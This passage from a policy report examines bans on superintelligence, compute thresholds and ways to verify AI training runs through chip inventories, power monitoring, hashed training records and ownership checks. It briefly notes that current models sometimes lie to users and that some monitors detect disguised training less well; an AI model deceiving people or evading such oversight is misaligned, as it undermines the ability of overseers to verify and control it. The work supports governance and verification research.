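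The change matters because a system that equals people at many tasks could fall under the first version but not the second. Even the narrower wording needs a list of domains and a choice of people to compare the system with. For example, a model that outperforms the average adult in 15 of 20 domains, but specialists in only four, exceeds humans across most domains only if it is compared with the average adult.

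The early summary also covered a system that developers could "easily" modify to reach the prohibited level. That would prevent a company from avoiding the ban by adding a filter to a superintelligent model and claiming it was no longer superintelligent. The short definition from 23 September omits this wording.

A more basic objection is that officials can measure a system's abilities only once it exists, and by then the developer may already have built what the law prohibits. Testing for the ability to destroy humanity would also be difficult and dangerous. The sponsors seem to have considered that a prohibited system might be built, because in their summary the new agency would "supervise the destruction" of any artificial superintelligence.

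Both drafts address this by also prohibiting earlier steps. MIRI's draft treaty bans activities that substantially increase the risk of superintelligence, and its limits on training and chips apply before anyone knows what a model can do. The bill includes both the pause at the 10²⁵ threshold and a separate ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

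Compute limits address the objection better than the list of precursors because a regulator can apply them to a training plan. A precursor is itself a capability, so it appears only in a working system, though probably an earlier and less dangerous one. The list may also cover too much. Scher and colleagues note that current models sometimes lie to their users, so a literal ban on systems able to deceive people could apply to chatbots already on sale.

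In a 2025 review of earlier proposals, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten suggested a "conditional AI safety treaty" that relies less on any single definition. Developers that exceeded a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could then pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

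Under this proposal, auditors would examine developers whose work exceeds the threshold, and the work could continue only if it passed the audit. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would face an audit but could keep the project, so governments could set the threshold fairly low. The treaty would still miss dangerous models below it. Much of the argument would also shift to the meaning of "unacceptable", which the institutes would have to decide in each case.

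### Cheaper training and moving thresholds

Better algorithms and data let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Suppose the amount needed falls to a third every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two years, and a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would no longer prevent it. To keep blocking such models, officials would have to lower the threshold to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP after four years, close to where MIRI's proposed monitoring now starts.

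Scher and colleagues accept the objection. They expect models trained at their limit to be more capable by the time any agreement takes effect, and they would let the parties change the thresholds. They thought their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that new development methods could weaken it. A coalition that adopted the same thresholds today would therefore have a smaller safety margin than they assumed.

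The texts differ most over who may change the thresholds. The table includes S. 2938, another Senate bill on advanced AI. Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, summarises the bill.

| Text | Main threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | the agency's head for 30 days, then its Executive Council |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (House bill) | 10²⁵ operations | the secretary of the new department, every year |
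| S. 2938 | 10²⁶ operations | the secretary of energy, with the approval of Congress |

The draft treaty has the fastest process for changing thresholds. The agency's head can change one at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council first seeks consensus and votes if it has found none after 24 hours. Ten of its 15 members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to keep a new threshold in force.

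The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, but none has a veto. China or the United States could therefore be outvoted on a limit that binds its own companies, which neither government is likely to accept. Scher and colleagues start with a council of only those two countries, partly so that few governments have to agree before the rules can change. Neither could outvote the other, but if they disagreed, the old limit would stay in place while training became cheaper.

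A yearly review suits companies better because they know the threshold when they plan a run. But it would be slow to respond if the secretary set the threshold in January and someone published a much more efficient method in February. Requiring Congress to approve each change protects companies from an impulsive official, but makes it quite likely that the threshold will be out of date.

### Restrictions on research

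Lowering the threshold repeatedly would soon bring small projects under the rules, so MIRI also wants to slow the improvements that would make lowering it necessary. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. They call these restrictions narrowly targeted and acknowledge that the agreement would give up some of AI's benefits.

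Ordinary researchers could still be affected. A run of 10²² FLOP costs $14,000, which many university departments can afford. A doctoral student planning one would have to send the agency the code and wait up to 30 days, or longer if the agency extended the review. The drafters point out that individuals rarely own 16 H100s. That is a good defence of the chip limit but a weaker one of the reporting threshold, because a student can rent the chips. The draft allows the agency to grant a presumption of approval to harmless kinds of work, which could help most of these researchers.

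For its restrictions on research, the draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include architectures, training algorithms, and ways of selecting or generating data. The definition leaves out methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting, so developers could continue to improve the instructions and tools around an existing model. Covering these methods would close that gap, but it would also extend the treaty to almost anyone who improves a chatbot prompt.

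## Checking which training run took place and who ran it

The draft treaty's limits on training would work only if a verifier, as researchers call it, could find out what a developer's chips had been used for. The verifier may be a government, an international agency or an auditor. A verifier has to establish how much computing took place, whether it was training, which model it produced, and which organisation controlled the run. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help with another. An electricity meter, for example, may show an inspector that a data centre is training a model, but not which model or who will own it.

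The wording of a commitment determines which question matters most:

| What the verifier must establish | Wording that depends on it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing took place | a threshold | the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Whether it was training | a restricted activity | OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning |
| Which model it produced | a model listed by name or defined by its characteristics | "Firm A will not train Model 7" |
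| Which organisation controlled it | a company listed by name, or an affiliate clause | the Entity List, the state laws' revenue test |

To apply some definitions, a verifier has to answer several of the four questions. For a threshold on cumulative training compute, the verifier also has to know which model each stage of training belonged to in order to add the stages up. A criterion based on purpose depends on what people intended, so even complete answers to all four questions might not show whether it is met.

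In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a scheme that later researchers have built on. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, developers would keep records to explain the snapshots, and governments would track chips from the factory. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 verification methods, drawing on 18 expert interviews. It concluded that the technical methods would probably not withstand a determined government without much more development. Several research groups published experiments in 2026, but most involved a single chip or simulated data.

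### How much computing took place

A verifier can start with an inventory in which each owner declares how many chips it has and where they are. Inspectors then check a random sample of the entries. If 5 percent of the entries in a register of 10,000 chips are wrong, checking 60 entries gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95).

A sample from the register can't reveal unregistered chips. To find these, verifiers would have to follow new chips from the factory and trace the ones already sold, which Baker and colleagues expect to be difficult. They cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped almost four million data-centre processors in 2023. Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence, data on power consumption and challenge inspections. This kind of international inventory is still a proposal.

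Data-centre inspections have a precedent in nuclear monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear facilities against their declared designs, sometimes during construction, and installs tamper-evident cameras. Inspectors could do the same at a data centre and count the servers. They would learn how many chips were there, and therefore the most computing the site could do, but not what the chips were doing.

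Suppose Firm A declares that it trained a model on 10,000 H100 chips for 60 days at 45 percent utilisation, meaning that the chips achieved 45 percent of their peak speed. The peak is 990 trillion operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the declaration implies

10,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.45 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Inspectors can count the chips, and meters can record how long they were active. Utilisation is much harder to check. Baker and colleagues report that it varies from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the hardware, software quality and type of work. Around 50 percent is common in training.

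How much an error matters depends on the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists proposed and enacted thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP. One of the proposals, a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, would prohibit all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table compares that limit with two thresholds already in law.

| True utilisation | Total computation | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ (Bilge)? | Above 10²⁶ (US states)? |
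|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | yes, narrowly | no | no |
| 45% (declared) | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | yes | no | no |
| 50% | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes | no |
| 90% | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes | no |

The run crosses Bilge's limit at a utilisation of 48.7 percent. If the verifier's estimate of 45 percent could be wrong by a tenth either way, the true figure lies between 40.5 and 49.5 percent, so nobody can tell whether the run was legal. If the error could be as large as the 30 percent that the European Commission accepts, a developer wanting to stay clearly below the limit would have to stop at an estimated 1.9 × 10²⁵.

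The same uncertainty is unlikely to change the result for the other two thresholds. Firm A's run would fall below the EU threshold only if its chips had averaged less than 19.5 percent of their peak speed, and it could reach 10²⁶ only if they had run at almost twice that peak. Even with 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's speed, the chips would have needed 97 percent utilisation to reach 10²⁶. The verifier can therefore rule out 10²⁶ from the inventory and the dates alone, and keep its most precise instruments for cases near a limit.

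It also needs a counting rule for repeated operations. During training, chips often calculate an intermediate result twice because that is quicker than fetching it from memory. An estimate based on power use includes the repetition, while one based on the model's size and training data leaves it out. If repeated operations added 15 percent to Firm A's total, it would rise to 2.7 × 10²⁵, above Bilge's limit, without making the model more capable.

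Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were active. Firm A's chips ran for 14.4 million chip-hours. If the verifier believes a competent developer would have achieved 50 percent utilisation, it will calculate that the declared run needed only about 13 million, leaving 1.4 million unexplained. Firm A may have written slow software, but the unexplained time would also be enough for another 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Baker and colleagues propose using a realistic estimate of the best achievable utilisation and, if necessary, helping honest developers to reach it.

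This accounting suits large projects. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for several months. At 40 percent utilisation, 2,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below that scale, and its reporting threshold is far below it. Exempting small data centres would make monitoring cheaper, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that even sites with hundreds of chips may be hard to exempt, because developers can train across several sites and need less computation as algorithms improve.

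### Whether it was training

Chips draw power differently during training than during inference, when they run a finished model. In training, they process a batch of data, exchange results and update the parameters, then begin again. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The parameter update was especially easy to recognise.

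A verifier could also use the chip's own readings of its power, memory and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used more than 1,400 labelled records covering over 100 hours. Its classifier reached 98 percent accuracy across nine types of chip, but did worse on some training that the researchers had disguised. This method needs no extra sensors, but the verifier has to trust readings from hardware that the developer controls.

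*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier first records the current a chip draws while doing the permitted work, then looks for departures from those recordings. In 23.4 hours of data from one H200, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 10,000 monitored chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which is reasonable if it is searching for a large training run. The experiment used a model with only 168 million parameters, and the check depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work.

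A single meter for a whole data centre would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Large training runs make power use rise and fall about once a second, as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated five-minute recordings. They detected at least 96 percent of the training runs that operators did not try to conceal, using two meter readings a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a data centre that never trained anything would set off about three alarms over the 288 five-minute periods in a day, unless the verifier combined the readings. Other kinds of computing can also produce a regular rhythm, so the method could mistake them for training. Nobody has yet tried it on measurements from a real data centre.

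Network monitoring could provide more detail. Devices approved by both sides would log a random sample of the data passing between servers, and analysts would check whether it matched the declared work. This might also help identify the model. But Baker and colleagues list both the devices and the analysis as unfinished research, and the strongest versions of this monitoring would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips.

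The line between training and inference would be unclear even with perfect measurements. Reinforcement learning is a form of training, but much of the time it takes is spent on the model writing answers, which is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may become an unreliable basis for rules as models use more compute to answer and as fine-tuning becomes more powerful. A commitment that required developers to declare every large use of their chips would depend less on this distinction.

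### Which model the run produced

The verifier next has to link the computation it has measured to a finished model. Under Shavit's scheme, each chip would occasionally save some of the model's parameters and compute a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if the parameters change. The developer would keep a transcript of each run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer which transcript matched each fingerprint. They would then retrain part of the model to check that the training described in the transcript produced the saved parameters. The scheme was still a design, and many chips already in use lacked the security features it needed.

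A chip that starts only with approved software could also sign a certificate listing the code and data it had used to produce a model. According to Baker and colleagues, programmers have built and published a limited version of this method. But researchers have repeatedly found flaws in chips' security features, and a verifier may not trust the company that made the chip.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a small reinforcement learning experiment that stored every training event in a chain of hashes, so that changing an old entry would break the chain. The paper notes that an intact chain shows that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the software correctly recorded what happened.

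A verifier can check the content of the training record by re-running part of the training. The developer saves the model at regular intervals. The verifier picks one interval at random, starts from the version saved at its beginning, applies the declared data and code, and compares the result with the version saved at its end. Researchers have tested versions of this method in limited experiments.

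An honest developer can fail an exact comparison because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice. Each addition rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Chips may add numbers in different orders or round them differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of a calculation that produces 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. Over a long run, such differences can accumulate and produce a different model.

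The verifier can accept small differences, but then it needs to know how large they can be in an honest run. Alternatively, the developer can fix the order of every operation. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a real training run built this way, so that an auditor can reproduce it exactly. Computing a hash of the model's state at every step slowed training on one server from 42,100 to 40,000 tokens a second, or about 5 percent. That figure doesn't include the slowdown from fixing the order. The auditor's software replays each chip's work in turn. On a single chip of the same kind, replaying Firm A's 60-day run would take more than 1,600 years, so a verifier would have to rely on samples for large runs.

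### Which organisation controlled the run

A model may pass through several companies before anyone checks who trained it. Suppose a fictional laboratory, Larch, plans a training run with a university, rents chips from a cloud company, and sells the finished model to a bank. A chip register would list the cloud company, a training record would identify the model, and the bank's customers would see only the bank's name. All this information could be accurate without showing whether Larch or the university directed the work, or whether Larch's former parent company still controlled Larch.

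Researchers have studied this question least. Baker and colleagues leave the ownership structures of AI companies out of their scope, although they think some of their methods could help. They focus mainly on agreements between states, where a government can answer for the companies on its territory. If a treaty prohibits a training run, the United States has breached it whether Larch or its parent was responsible for the run. Under the state laws, by contrast, Larch's duties depend on who controls it. Sensors can't detect who that is, because the current a chip draws doesn't depend on who pays for it.

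Who controls the chips can affect the other measurements too. Baker and colleagues count scattered chips as one cluster only if a single entity controls them, so the verifier must know who controls the chips before adding them up. The draft treaty's 16-chip rule partly avoids this problem by counting all the chips in one place together.

Cloud companies already have some of the evidence, because they bill customers by the chip-hour. A provider could check a customer's identity, record how many chips it used and for how long, and report large customers to the verifier. If Firm A had rented its chips, its declared 14.4 million chip-hours should match the provider's invoices. International reporting of this kind is still a proposal, although exporters are already expected to keep records of checks on data-centre customers under the American rule on remote access. An invoice names only the company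 that signed the contract. To connect that company with a parent, the verifier would need ownership records like those New York and Illinois will collect.

Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to decide who is to blame for a violation. A cloud company or host government can be expected to notice a violation before an international agency does. Suspicion falls on the customer if the company or government reports the violation, but a company or government that stays silent may be complicit. Blaming a cloud company for its silence is fair only if it could have noticed the violation, and a company that has promised its customers privacy may know how many chips they use but not what they are training.

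The proposal also doesn't cover joint projects, or models that are transferred after training. Shavit accepts that nobody could detect every copy once a model's parameters exist. A declaration could still name the organisation that ordered the run, the owner of the chips and everyone entitled to receive the parameters. If each authorised transfer included the model's hash, the verifier could match the bank's copy with Larch's training record. The bank would have to declare any further training, because that would change the hash.

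People can explain relationships that don't appear in any technical record. Published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, not counting most of the staff who build and run data centres. Under the programme Baker and colleagues outline, a developer would regularly send employees to an office secured by the verifier, where they could privately read the parts of the developer's declaration that concerned their work and point out anything false. Interviews would also reach employees who hadn't planned to report anything.

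Whistleblowers could help with all four questions and with purpose criteria. Whistleblower programmes are also the method most ready to use, since other fields already have them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid informants about $600 million in 2023. It is unclear how well a programme would work against a small, loyal team, and automation may leave fewer people who know about a run.

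### Confidentiality and cost

Developers have good reason to fear these checks, because a foreign inspector might steal their parameters, data and code, which are their most valuable property. Inspectors under START could measure a missile without obtaining its design, but an inspector who copied a model would have something as useful as the original.

Baker and colleagues propose re-running training in a computer centre that both sides help to secure. The verifier would supply and operate the machines, while the developer would control what information left the building, perhaps allowing out only a pass or a fail. Some chips also offer Confidential Computing, which lets an agreed program examine data without revealing them to the person running it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. The pilot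 tested models for safety and did not check whether a training record was true. A shared centre is more convincing for rival states because it relies less on the security of the developer's own chips.

The cost of checking depends on the method. At $2 per chip-hour, Firm A's run cost $28.8 million, so re-running a random 1 percent of it on similar chips would cost about $288,000. That is affordable, although building the secure centre would cost more. Putting a sensor on every chip would mean making and installing millions of devices, while one sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Replacing chips whose security features are too weak would cost the most. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so they suggest starting with whistleblower programmes and with devices that can be added to existing chips.
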